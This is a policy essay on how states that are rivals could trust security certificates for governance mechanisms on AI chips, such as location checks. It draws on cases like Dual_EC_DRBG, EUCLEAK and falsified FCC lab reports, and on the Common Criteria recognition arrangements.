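# Trust in security evaluators when chip vendors, laboratories and verifying states are rivals

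## What a security certificate must assure when the parties are rivals

A security certificate is a signed statement that a product meets a written set of security requirements. Banks want one before they issue a payment card, and governments want one before they connect an encryption device to their networks, because neither can take every product apart to check it. AI chips, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, may also come to need certificates. The United States has controlled their export since 2022, and researchers have proposed treaties under which states would limit how they use the chips. Either kind of rule could rely on a governance mechanism, a feature in or attached to the chip that helps enforce the rule or verify compliance, such as a check on the chip's location. One state, the verifying state, wants proof that another, the host state, follows the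 rule, so somebody has to certify that the mechanism works and does nothing else. If the two states are rivals, it is far from obvious whose signature both would accept.

### From the vendor to the party that relies on the certificate

Under the Common Criteria, an international standard that many governments use to certify commercial products such as smart cards and network equipment, a vendor starts by writing down what its product protects and against which attacks. It then hires and pays an evaluator, a laboratory that examines the product against those requirements. The laboratory receives samples and design documents in confidence, and it sees more of the design when the vendor seeks a higher level of assurance. It tries to break the product and writes a report. A certification body, often a state agency, reviews the report, sends back questions and signs the certificate. Another organisation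 has accredited the laboratory, formally confirming that it is competent and impartial.

The vendor pays for the evaluation, the laboratory sees the design, and the certification body sees mostly the laboratory's account of it. The buyer, who suffers if they are all wrong, sees only the certificate and a public summary. Buyers accept this because they trust the agency that signs the certificate, which is usually their own government's or an ally's. A rival state has no such reason to accept it. It would have to believe that the written requirements covered its own concerns, that the laboratory examined the chip thoroughly, that nobody pressured the laboratory or the agency, and that the delivered chips match the samples tested.

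Enforcement of chip export rules lacks even the beginnings of such a chain. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses three candidates for checking exported chips: the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers American export controls; the exporting company itself; and independent auditors accredited by BIS under a system that does not exist. All three would answer to American rules, and their main task would be to find chips and vet customers, not to examine a chip's design for hidden functions.

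### A chip with a location check

Location checks are among the mechanisms closest to use. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market for AI chips, has developed one, and in late 2026 it announced that certain cloud providers outside the United States would have to use it, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In the version researchers have discussed most, the chip proves its identity and servers at known locations time its replies.

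The proof of identity rests on remote attestation, a procedure that lets a distant party check that a device is a particular device running particular software, without learning more than that. The distant party sends a fresh random number. The chip combines the number with a digest of its firmware (the low-level software that starts it up) and signs the result with a secret key that should never leave the chip. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old answer. The procedure depends on the hardware root of trust, the small part of the chip that holds the key and takes the first measurement of the software, and which everyone else has to trust. On Nvidia's data-centre chips, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes them, the root is an identity fused into the hardware, and whoever checks a signature must also trust the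 vendor's hierarchy of signing keys. A vendor acting in bad faith, or under orders from its government, could therefore vouch for a device that is not the chip it is supposed to be.

Location follows from the speed of light. The think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) worked out the idea for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance between chip and server is

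D = 200 × T

where D is in kilometres and T is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. In practice the server measures the round trip and halves it. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a correctly signed reply after 3 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. It may be in Singapore, but it cannot be in China.

A slow reply proves nothing about where a chip is, because the host can delay it and internet traffic may take an indirect route. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai and 349 between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. It therefore proposes a hard limit on reply time. If a reply takes longer, nobody may rule out that the chip is in a forbidden country. A fast reply is much better evidence, though a determined host might use a radio link to beat the signal speed assumed for fibre. Calculating with the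 speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, closes that loophole, but the check would then fail to clear many honestly placed chips, perhaps more than half judging by IAPS's rough trials.

Precision depends on how near the servers are. Alpay and Alpay tried the method on rented machines. In a test with 30 public servers, the smallest circle they could draw had a radius of 3,168 kilometres, and they could exclude 9 of 11 decoy cities. When 168 measuring stations around the world timed their connections to a rented Nvidia B200 chip, the estimate fell within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre, and they could exclude all 11. They had discarded a 169th station because its registered position could not have been right. A larger weakness is that whoever runs the servers can falsify the result. IAPS cites work in which an attacker who controlled a third of them shifted a device's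 apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Nvidia owns the servers in its version of the method, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

A fast reply shows where the key is, but the chip may be elsewhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an adversary with physical access to a chip can potentially extract its key. A host that copied the key could put it on a cheap device near the server in Kuala Lumpur and run the chip in Shenzhen. The location check can therefore be no more reliable than the root of trust that protects the key.

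### The verifier's assurance and the host's assurance

The two states want different assurances from an examination of this chip. The verifier wants confidence that the device reports truthfully and that the host cannot fool it. The host wants confidence that the device does nothing beyond its agreed function, such as leaking secrets or shutting down equipment. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on both kinds of assurance for decades. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Brotz combines them in a single test, that the equipment must have the agreed functionality and no more.

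The two sides' questions require different tests in the laboratory, even though one examination could in principle serve both. If an evaluator spends three months trying to defeat the location check by probing the chip for the key, replaying old answers and loading altered firmware, and fails every time, the verifying state learns a good deal. But the host learns nothing about whether the same firmware would respond to an undocumented command to report what the chip is computing, or to stop. If the evaluator instead reads the firmware line by line, records everything the chip transmits, and finds only signed replies, the host gets some reassurance, but the verifying state still does not know whether a skilled technician with the right microscope could copy the key.

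Some features strengthen one assurance but weaken the other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure around an AI chip and a secure processor, which could make the chip destroy itself if anyone tried to extract the key. This protects the verifying state well, but it also puts a self-destruct device, possibly designed by a rival, in the host's data centre. The host has reason to be suspicious, because IAPS, which advocates location checks, lists remote lockdown and throttling among the actions that regulators might one day take against chips in the wrong place.

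Nvidia states that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors (hidden functions that give someone unauthorised access or control). *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, adds that the delay method needs neither kill switches nor backdoors. That is correct, but it covers only what the method requires. The Chinese authorities, who questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips in 2025, could accept it and still ask what else the chips contain.

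The two sides disagree less about designing equipment than about testing it. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) lists fourteen design principles for equipment that measures nuclear warheads. Only two matter to the host alone: a failure must not release secrets, and no secrets may remain in the equipment once the power is off. Two others, tamper-indicating features and protection from unauthorised access, matter mainly to the monitoring side. The remaining ten, including simplicity, minimal functionality and complete documentation, help both. Each side also refuses any "black box", a part that it does not fully understand. An AI chip does badly by this standard because it has billions of transistors, its vendor keeps much of the design secret, and inspection of a finished chip can recover only part of what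 the documents leave out.

The host and the verifying state also worry about different periods, the host mostly about what happened before a chip was delivered and the verifying state about what happens afterwards. An exported chip arrives with whatever the vendor put into it and then stays in the host's hands for years. Brotz classes equipment by the last party to have had sole control of it, even if that party bought it off the shelf. Even a thorough examination at the factory therefore cannot permanently assure the verifying state.

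### Two meanings of "certification"

The term "certification" also causes confusion because it means different things in information security and arms control. MacArthur and colleagues quote a general information security definition of certification as a comprehensive assessment of whether a system's security controls work as intended and meet its requirements. That definition does not depend on who is worried or about what. In arms control, certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the equipment is safe in its facilities and will not reveal secrets. The monitoring side's process is called authentication.

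When an engineer at a commercial laboratory calls a location check "certified", they mean that it passed against its written requirements, which may cover only resistance to spoofing. An arms inspector would take the word to mean that the host is satisfied that the device leaks nothing, which the laboratory may never have examined. The meaning of "authentication" also varies by application, as Tolk (2015) observes in *Authentication in Arms Control*. In computing, a chip authenticates itself by proving its identity. In arms inspection, authentication means confidence that the hardware and software report accurately, and that the data came from the right equipment, at the right time, unaltered. The terms "verifier's assurance" and "host's assurance" avoid both ambiguities.

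### Export control and reciprocal treaty

Under an export control, the verifying state is also the vendor's home state and needs no other state's consent. The US government can require Nvidia to track its chips, as the Chip Security Act would. Congressional leaders cleared that bill in late 2026 for inclusion in the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The state hosting the chips need not be the one the rule targets. Smugglers typically send chips through a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia, so a location check may monitor Malaysian data centres to keep chips out of China.

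The host can refuse to buy, as China showed with the H200, an older Nvidia chip that Washington cleared for sale there in December 2025. Beijing restricted imports while encouraging companies to use domestic processors, and around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping them, without a public explanation. The reported motive for Beijing's restrictions is industrial policy, so the episode is weak evidence that a more trustworthy certificate would have changed the decision.

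A reciprocal treaty needs the consent of both states. Each is the host in its own data centres and the verifier in the other's, which makes it both Prover and Verifier in the terms Harack, Trager and colleagues use in *Verification for International AI Governance*. For them, a central political difficulty is the belief that the openness needed to demonstrate compliance makes a state less secure. MacArthur and colleagues take some comfort from reciprocity, because a host that exploits its position knows that it will be the visitor next time, and either side can veto the equipment. But they assume that both sides want the agreement to succeed and set aside the case in which one does not. Even among specialists who share that assumption, *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* describes the challenge of giving both sides the same level of assurance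 at once.

This reassurance depends on a symmetry that AI chips would strain. Two nuclear powers that inspect each other's warheads each build their own, whereas American companies design the most advanced AI chips and both the United States and China use them. When the United States checks an Nvidia chip in Shanghai, the keys come from an American vendor, so China has reason to be suspicious. When China checks an Nvidia chip in Texas, that vendor is subject to American law, so China must consider whether Washington had a false identity issued. The United States would face the same problem when checking chips in Shanghai made by Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for any check built into the chip itself.

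| Relationship | Export control | Reciprocal treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying state and host state | Rivals if the chips go to China; if they go to a third country, the rival is the state to which smugglers may divert them | Rivals, each in both roles |
| Vendor and the two states | The vendor answers to the verifying state, so the host suspects hidden functions | Home-made chips: the vendor answers to the host, so the verifying state suspects false reports. Imports from the other party: as under export control |
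| Nvidia and Huawei | Huawei gains if buyers come to distrust Nvidia's chips | Each may have to open designs that the other would like to see |

Transformer reports the argument that compulsory tracking could drive foreign buyers towards Huawei, though it judges Huawei's chips to be far behind in quality and scale. Nvidia would therefore benefit commercially if foreign customers trusted the certificate, while Huawei would gain from their doubts. A laboratory that examined both companies' designs under a treaty would also hold secrets that each company would like to have from the other, so the vendors would have their own reason, separate from their governments', to care who the evaluator is.

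## How an evaluation can fail or be corrupted

A mistake or deception at any stage, from drafting the requirements to delivering the chip, can make a certificate wrong. The standard may be weak, or the sample may not represent the product. The laboratory may miss a flaw, conceal one it finds, or report one that does not exist. It may also leak the design to a competitor or an intelligence service. The chip that reaches the customer may differ from the one that passed.

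### A weak standard

If the written requirements contain a flaw, even a competent and honest laboratory will approve products that have it. The best-documented example is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted as a standard in 2006. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, had supplied it. Computers make encryption keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages.

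The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is easy to multiply a point by a whole number and practically impossible to work backwards to the number. In simplified form, the generator holds a secret number s. It publishes most of the first coordinate of the point sQ as its output, and takes its next secret number from the first coordinate of sP. Suppose somebody knows a number e for which P = eQ. They can rebuild sQ from the output, guessing the few missing bits, and then calculate

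e × (sQ) = s × (eQ) = sP

which gives them the next secret number and every output after it. Whoever generated the two points could easily know e. Nobody else can calculate it, so a laboratory could test a finished product for years without learning whether such a person exists. The only useful evidence is how Q was chosen.

John Kelsey of NIST asked exactly that in October 2004. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reproduces the reply from Don Johnson, who had presented the method at a NIST workshop. Johnson said that the NSA had vetoed a more transparent way of generating Q and that he was not allowed to discuss the idea publicly. Kelsey wrote ten years later that he had not seen why this mattered. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that the standard could contain a backdoor. NIST kept the standard, saying it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number.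 A revision in March 2007 had made the backdoor easier to exploit, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*. NIST withdrew the method only in April 2014, seven months after newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had engineered the weakness. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) traces the failure to NIST not expecting the NSA to act as an adversary. When NIST found no evidence that the method had been corrupted, it did not go on to ask whether it could have been.

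Laboratories certified products that contained Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard that was suspected of having a back door. The NSA wanted the standard to keep the elliptic curve points it had supplied, partly so that existing devices could pass validation, and a product had to use those points to be certified. Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013) reported that 66 of 401 validated implementations included the generator and that six of those offered no other. Most customers therefore had an alternative, but RSA Security had made the generator the default in its encryption software, reportedly after the NSA paid it $10 million. The laboratories had done nothing wrong by their own rules. A standard for a location check would fix similar details, such as the curve that the chip uses for its signatures, and a rival would need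 to know where each of them came from.

### An unrepresentative sample

A vendor that supplies its own samples can send only unaltered chips. Picking the samples at random can still miss tampering if few chips are altered. If one chip in a hundred carries an altered circuit, a random sample of ten will contain no altered chips about nine times in ten.

The data may also come from another product. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which authorises radio-emitting devices for sale in the United States, began proceedings against SLG-CPC, a laboratory in Dongguan, China. According to the FCC's *Order Instituting Proceeding to Withdraw Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), the laboratory had submitted identical test data for different products. FCC staff confronted it with several groups of matching reports in March. In April the laboratory admitted the duplication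 and named 21 other affected authorisations, bringing the total to 33. An American body had accredited SLG-CPC, and the FCC had recognised it since 2021.

The FCC's findings are still tentative, and the tests concerned radio emissions, which are much simpler to test than resistance to a skilled attacker. But the case is a fair test of accreditation, because an accredited laboratory submitted reports on roughly 300 applications, each with a signed statement of accuracy, and about one in ten of the reports was apparently false. In July the FCC's *Chairman Carr Announces National Security Enforcement Actions* (2026) described a second laboratory, in Shenzhen, with identical reports behind 40 products. One pair of matching reports covered wireless earbuds and a small desktop computer.

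### A missed flaw

Honest laboratories can examine the right product against a sound standard and still miss a serious flaw. Two examples involve Infineon, a German manufacturer of security chips.

The flaw known as ROCA was present from at least 2012 in devices certified under both the Common Criteria and the American standard for cryptographic equipment. It affected how Infineon's software generated keys for RSA, an encryption system whose security depends on nobody being able to work out which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a published number. The software chose primes with a recognisable structure, which made it feasible to find them. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017) reported in *ROCA* that an attacker needed only the public key and rented computing power costing $40 to $80 for a 1,024-bit key or $20,000 to $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key. The researchers found the flaw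 in January 2017 without opening a chip, by looking for statistical patterns in large numbers of keys that smart cards had produced. They counted about 760,000 vulnerable keys in use and thought the true number might be a hundred or a thousand times higher.

EUCLEAK lasted longer. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, estimates that the flaw survived 14 years and about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, all at the two highest levels of resistance to attack. It concerns ECDSA, a common method of digital signature. To sign a message, the chip picks a fresh secret number k and calculates

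s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N

where h is a digest of the message, d is the chip's permanent private key, N is a public constant, and r and s together form the signature. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can solve the equation for d. Infineon's software took slightly different times to compute k⁻¹ depending on its inputs, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the timing.

Roche could not choose the private key inside his target, a YubiKey login token, so he practised on a programmable smart card with a similar Infineon chip. He noticed the uneven timing, spent two years reconstructing what the software did, then repeated the attack on the token. An attacker needs a few minutes with the opened device, considerable skill and equipment costing about €10,000. These requirements make the attack a small risk for the owner of a login token, but they would not protect a location check,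 because the likely attacker there is the host itself. Security chips are also easier to evaluate than AI chips. Their makers deliberately keep them simple so that evaluators can examine them thoroughly, which no one could do with an AI chip.

### Findings concealed, leaked or invented

Outsiders cannot tell from a pass alone whether the laboratory found no flaws or found one and kept quiet. The full evaluation report would help, but they rarely see it. The sec-certs database records that when one of the chip families on Roche's list was evaluated again in 2025, the laboratory's report stayed confidential.

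Dual_EC_DRBG is a documented case of silence, though by members of a standards committee rather than a laboratory. Two employees of the Canadian company Certicom had discovered how to exploit its backdoor by January 2005. They apparently never told the committee they sat on, as Bernstein and colleagues found, and Certicom applied for a patent instead.

Handling a flaw responsibly also means keeping it secret for a time. The ROCA researchers gave Infineon eight months before they published. Roche told Infineon, the affected vendors and the French and German certification bodies about EUCLEAK in April 2024, and published it in September. For nearly five months, two governments knew of a way to copy keys from chips in use worldwide. Nothing suggests that either misused it, but a rival state that relied on those chips would have had to take that on trust. An agreement between rivals would have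 to settle who hears of a flaw first.

Even a partial leak of what a laboratory knows can do damage. After the ROCA team announced its discovery but before it released the method, outsiders began rebuilding the attack from the little that was public. *Reconstructing ROCA* (Bernstein and Lange, 2017) presents this work as a study of how quickly an attack can be reconstructed in this way. An evaluator has far more information than an announcement contains, and Roche would hardly have needed two years if he had had Infineon's source code. A leaked design file therefore hurts the vendor commercially and shows attackers where to look. If the file describes a governance mechanism, the leak also threatens the verifier's assurance.

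False accusations are damaging because nobody can prove that a backdoor is absent. Proving that one is present and deliberate is also hard. In *The strange story of “Extended Random”*, the cryptographer Matthew Green remarks that some innocent explanation nearly always fits the evidence. Suspicion can also spread without malice. After EUCLEAK became known, some people feared that German identity cards were vulnerable because they also use Infineon chips. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) cleared the cards within weeks, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. Germans could reasonably accept that finding, but a rival state might point out that the BSI had also certified most of the flawed chips.

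A vendor's best protection is to insist that an accuser describe the flaw precisely enough for others to test. Roche described his attack in that much detail, and the security firm NCC Group took on a request to duplicate it (Kondziela 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). If a state announces a backdoor but withholds the details, perhaps citing its intelligence sources, others cannot test its claim this way.

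### A shipped product that differs from the one tested

Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, used Dual_EC_DRBG in one of its operating systems. In 2012, according to press accounts cited by Kostyuk and Landau, a group linked to the Chinese government broke in and replaced the constants in Juniper's code, which let the group use the backdoor itself. Until Juniper announced the intrusion in December 2015, customers were installing the altered software. Examining the earlier code would not have revealed the change.

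Legitimate changes also cause problems, because a certificate covers a particular version and a vendor that repairs a flaw creates a new one. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, replaced Infineon's software with its own in May 2024, so for a while a buyer was safer with the new version than with the one evaluators had approved. The BSI issued three new certificates for Infineon chips with repaired software. An AI chip would need firmware updates throughout its life, and either its certificate would lapse with each update or somebody would have to examine each one. Even then, the examiners would have to show that the code they read is the code that runs, which British inspectors struggled to do with Huawei's equipment.

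For ordinary electronics, regulators can buy products in shops and retest them. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026) proposes revised rules for such checks and a confidential channel for reporting violations.

### Incompetence, commercial pressure and state direction

A wrong certificate can have quite different causes. Nothing on record suggests that the laboratories that passed Infineon's chips were dishonest, and Roche describes such laboratories as highly skilled, but they all missed the same flaw.

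The FCC cases are harder to classify. SLG-CPC blamed "inadequate, non-systematic review procedures", and the Shenzhen laboratory blamed negligent engineers. The FCC tentatively calls SLG-CPC's conduct wilful, but its legal definition of that word includes careless disregard of the rules. Commercial pressure seems the most likely explanation, because copying an old report is cheaper than testing a new product, and a laboratory that works quickly and never fails a product will attract customers. The FCC presents the cases as a matter of national security, but its order against SLG-CPC contains no evidence that the Chinese state was involved in the false reports. Its separate rules excluding laboratories under a foreign adversary's control do not depend on such evidence.

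The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG was a case of state direction, exerted partly through commercial pressure. RSA Security's business staff, rather than its technologists, agreed to the NSA's terms. American and German intelligence went further with the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG by secretly owning it.

It is seldom possible to tell from one wrong certificate why the evaluation failed, but a pattern of errors may show the cause. An incompetent laboratory fails sound products as well as passing bad ones. A laboratory under commercial pressure errs in favour of whoever pays. A laboratory under state direction may do excellent work for years and lie about a single product. The right remedy depends on the cause. Proficiency tests catch incompetent laboratories, and the threat of losing recognition deters those that cheat for money, but a laboratory acting for its government would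 pass the tests easily and might not mind losing recognition.

### How much a pass is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much concealment harms the party that relies on the certificate. Before any testing, the chance that a product contains a backdoor is p = 10%. An honest laboratory finds a backdoor, if there is one, with probability d = 60%. A rival's laboratory is equally skilled but conceals what it finds with probability c = 80%. A sound product always passes.

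A product with a backdoor passes if the laboratory misses the backdoor or conceals it. The chance of that is

m = 1 − d(1 − c)

which is 0.4 for an honest laboratory and 0.88 for the rival's. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a product has a backdoor even though it passed is

P(backdoor | pass) = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

For a pass from the rival's laboratory, this gives 0.088 / 0.988, or 8.9%. A pass from one's own laboratory gives 0.04 / 0.94, or 4.3%. If both laboratories pass the product and their misses are independent, the two values of m can be multiplied, and the same calculation gives 3.8%. A pass from the rival's laboratory therefore lowers the estimate by about one percentage point on its own, and by about half a point when added to a pass from one's own.

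| Assumptions | Pass from rival's laboratory | Pass from own laboratory | Pass from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Chance before testing is 50% | 46.8% | 28.6% | 26.0% |
| Both laboratories find 90% of backdoors | 8.4% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Rival conceals nothing | 4.3% | 4.3% | 1.7% |
| Rival conceals everything | 10% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Both laboratories miss the same backdoors | 8.9% | 4.3% | 4.3% |

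Better equipment makes a rival laboratory's certificate barely more trustworthy, because a laboratory that finds more flaws also has more to conceal. Its honesty matters much more. It is also doubtful that laboratories miss flaws independently, since they read the same literature and use similar tools. About 80 evaluations missed EUCLEAK. If each had had an independent 5% chance of catching it, the chance of all of them missing it would have been less than 2%. Either each evaluation had almost no chance of catching the flaw, or they all missed it for the same reason.

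If we assume that a sound product always passes, every accusation is true. Suppose instead that a hostile laboratory fails one sound product in ten. Among 1,000 products, it would correctly accuse 60 of the 100 with backdoors and wrongly accuse 90 of the 900 without them, so only 40% of its accusations would be right.

A single figure for concealment is also too simple, because a laboratory under state direction has reason to conceal its own government's backdoors but little reason to conceal another government's. Its certificate is therefore most persuasive when it goes against its own government's interest. If an American laboratory passes an Nvidia chip, China should apply something like the 80% figure. If a Chinese laboratory passes the same chip, the United States has no cause to suspect that the laboratory is covering up an American backdoor, though it might worry that the laboratory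 has found weaknesses in the location check and saved them for later use.

### What certificates still achieve

Still, certificates are worth having, even between rivals. Most flaws are accidents, and evaluation removes many of them. Before Roche found the uneven timing, he had tried and failed to break the central step of Infineon's signature calculation. Years of evaluation had presumably helped to harden that step. He also advises people to keep using the affected login tokens, which are still safer than none.

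Certification also makes cheating harder and riskier. A laboratory that lies must sign a statement that others can later compare with the product or with its other reports, which is how the copied FCC reports could be recognised. The NSA had to steer a standard through several committees, silence a participant and pay for its adoption. Because the standard was public, outsiders described the backdoor within about a year. The United States lost some credibility when the backdoor was exposed, and an adversary apparently used it for its own purposes.

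NIST nevertheless recovered. It advised against the method within days of the 2013 reports, reviewed its own procedures and published its principles for comment. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST remains the only viable source of internationally trusted encryption standards. They give much of the credit to habits it had formed when it chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through an open competition, in which cryptographers attacked one another's proposals in public. People who distrusted the American government could accept the result because they could check it themselves. Although an encryption algorithm can be published without harm, a chip vendor would lose a great deal by publishing its designs.

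## National certification schemes and recognition between them

Vendors of security products have long complained about paying for much the same examination in one country after another. Jonathan Rolf, until recently the director of the American certification body, told Daly (2026) in an interview that keeping products certified can cost a vendor hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, perhaps over a million. Many governments have therefore agreed on mutual recognition, under which each accepts the others' certificates without repeating the examination. The best-known such agreement for security products is the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA). The United States belongs to it, but China does not and has built its own system on the same standard.

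### How the Arrangement works

Some CCRA members run a certification scheme and issue certificates, which the other members agree to recognise. The rest only accept certificates. The CCRA membership list has 18 issuing members, including the United States, Germany, France, Japan, India, Turkey and Singapore. According to CCRA's *News and Events*, Ukraine, Bangladesh and Cyprus joined as accepting members in 2025, bringing total membership to 36.

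A state that only wants to accept certificates needs little more than the consent of the existing members, because its mistakes would harm only itself. A state that wants to issue them has to let the other members examine its work, in a procedure called shadow certification. Under CCRA's *Management Committee Operating Procedures* (2004), a visiting team first reads the scheme's policies and procedures. It then spends two weeks with the certification body and reviews at least two evaluations, and the certifiers who handled them should be available for interview. Established schemes undergo similar checks every few years.

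A two-week visit is long enough for experienced certifiers to notice that their counterparts do not understand an attack on a smart card, but it is a poor way to find out whether those counterparts would hide a flaw on their government's orders. The members directly involved also agree on which evaluations to open, so a scheme could steer the visitors away from an embarrassing one. The procedure suited the states that first signed the Arrangement in 1998 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany) because they were allies and worried much more about each other's competence than about each other's loyalty.

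The Arrangement also limits how much assurance members have to recognise. The Common Criteria define seven evaluation assurance levels, with the seventh the most demanding. CCRA's *Certified Products* puts the ceiling at level 2, with an optional addition for how the vendor repairs flaws. Recognition can go above this only if the certificate follows a collaborative protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product, written by an international group of experts and endorsed by the members. Any other certificate at level 3 or higher counts as level 2 abroad. Until 2014 the ceiling was level 4.

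At level 2 the vendor gives the laboratory a description of the product's interfaces and an outline of its design. The laboratory repeats some of the vendor's tests and looks for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. It does not normally see source code or circuit designs, which the standard first requires at level 4. The Infineon security chips in which researchers found the EUCLEAK vulnerability had passed evaluations at the highest levels of resistance to attack. A separate agreement covers higher levels in Europe, but members outside Europe were required to recognise the chips' certification only up to level 2.

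Level 2 would be far too low for a governance mechanism on an AI chip, because it assumes a much weaker attacker than a host state. It would give the host even less assurance, since a laboratory that has seen neither the circuits nor the firmware can say almost nothing about hidden functions. A new protection profile for AI chips could include stricter requirements, but the people writing it would have to agree on them first.

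The Arrangement also lets a member decline a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national, international or European law. It explicitly allows a member to refuse a certificate for a product's use in protecting classified information. Because each state writes its own laws, it can in effect widen the exception whenever it likes. Advanced AI chips already fall under national security laws in both the United States and China, so either could easily invoke such a clause.

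Even full recognition commits a member to little. Canada's signals intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment, states on the Canadian scheme's website (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, *Common Criteria*) that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty by the agency or by anyone who recognises the certificate. Members can also stop issuing certificates, as Britain did in 2019 because it thought that evaluating individual products mattered less and less to overall security. Britain still accepts certificates from others.

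Even allies within the Arrangement disagree about cryptography. Daly asked Rolf whether the United States would be reluctant to accept cryptographic testing done in Italy, Germany or France. Rolf replied that outside organisations could do some of it, but he called cryptography "kind of a US-held specialty" and praised the testing programme at NIST. He also said that national algorithms do not fully align. For example, some governments want to combine new algorithms that resist quantum computers with older ones, but the United States does not endorse this. A location check consists largely of cryptography, so an agreement on AI chips would face this disagreement from the start.

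### Rivals inside the Arrangement, and China and Russia outside it

Several pairs of hostile states belong to the Arrangement. India issues certificates, and Pakistan, whose point of contact is its Ministry of Defence, has agreed to recognise them. Turkey issues certificates, and Greece accepts them through its National Intelligence Service. The Digital Security Authority of Cyprus announced that from July 2025 the country would recognise certificates, in principle including those of Turkey, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus. Israel has undertaken to accept certificates issued by Qatar and Malaysia, with which it has no diplomatic relations.

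These cases are only mildly encouraging. In each pair, only one side issues certificates, so the two have not agreed to exchange them on equal terms. Recognition covers only low assurance levels, and the exceptions clause lets a defence ministry refuse a certificate where it matters most. Recognition also does not oblige anyone to buy a certified product, so a Pakistani official who distrusts an Indian certificate can choose a product with a German one. Under a treaty on AI chips, the verifying state would not have that choice, because it would have to judge the chips the other side actually uses.

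Neither China nor Russia, the United States' two main strategic rivals, belongs to either class of member. Russia has a national version of the Common Criteria and its own certification system. The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, part of the defence ministry, certifies most security products, while the FSB, a security service, handles cryptography. Some foreign vendors seeking Russian approval have let inspectors read their source code under supervision.

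China has reasons besides pride to be wary of joining the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. As an issuing member, it would have to open evaluations to visitors from other members' agencies, some of which are intelligence agencies. As an accepting member, it would have to recognise certificates from the American scheme, which shares an address with the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland. Existing members would also have concerns. Kallberg (2012), in *The Common Criteria Meets Realpolitik*, listed the militarisation of cyberspace among the obstacles to making the Common Criteria a global standard.

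### China's standard and its certification bodies

China is not a member of the Arrangement, but it uses the same evaluation method. Its national standard GB/T 18336, which is recommended rather than compulsory, is a Chinese version of ISO/IEC 15408, the Common Criteria as published by the International Organization for Standardization. China first adopted it in 2001, and the 2024 edition follows the international text of 2022. Evaluators in Beijing and Bonn therefore use the same assurance levels and largely the same vocabulary. However, a level 4 certificate from either city is not automatically recognized in the other, because recognition depends on the Arrangement and not on the standard.

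Technical Committee 260 (TC260) maintains GB/T 18336 and other Chinese security standards. Its recent standards include a data format for lists of software components and requirements for cryptographic authentication, according to *Published National Standards Under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation.

The body most likely to evaluate a foreign chip in China is the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center (CNITSEC). According to its own account, *China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center* (2017), CNITSEC is an evaluation facility authorised by the central government and has operated since 1998. It evaluates products and systems and runs the China National Vulnerability Database of Information Security (CNNVD), which collects reports of security flaws. By then it had completed "hundreds" of national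 security reviews and evaluated thousands of domestic and foreign products. The account does not mention the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service.

Others say that the centre, CNITSEC, belongs to the Ministry of State Security. Kozy (2022), a former FBI employee, says in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that the ministry's technical arm, the 13th Bureau, set up the centre. Kozy cites state documents from 2009 to 2013 that list Wu Shizhong as director of both the centre and the bureau. The security firm Recorded Future reached the same conclusion in *China’s Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers*, but noted that the centre has never officially acknowledged the tie. Wu was still a deputy head of the national committee on information security standards in January 2016. The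 ministry may have reorganised since then, because Recorded Future's *BIETA*, published in October 2025, refers to the "former 13th Bureau".

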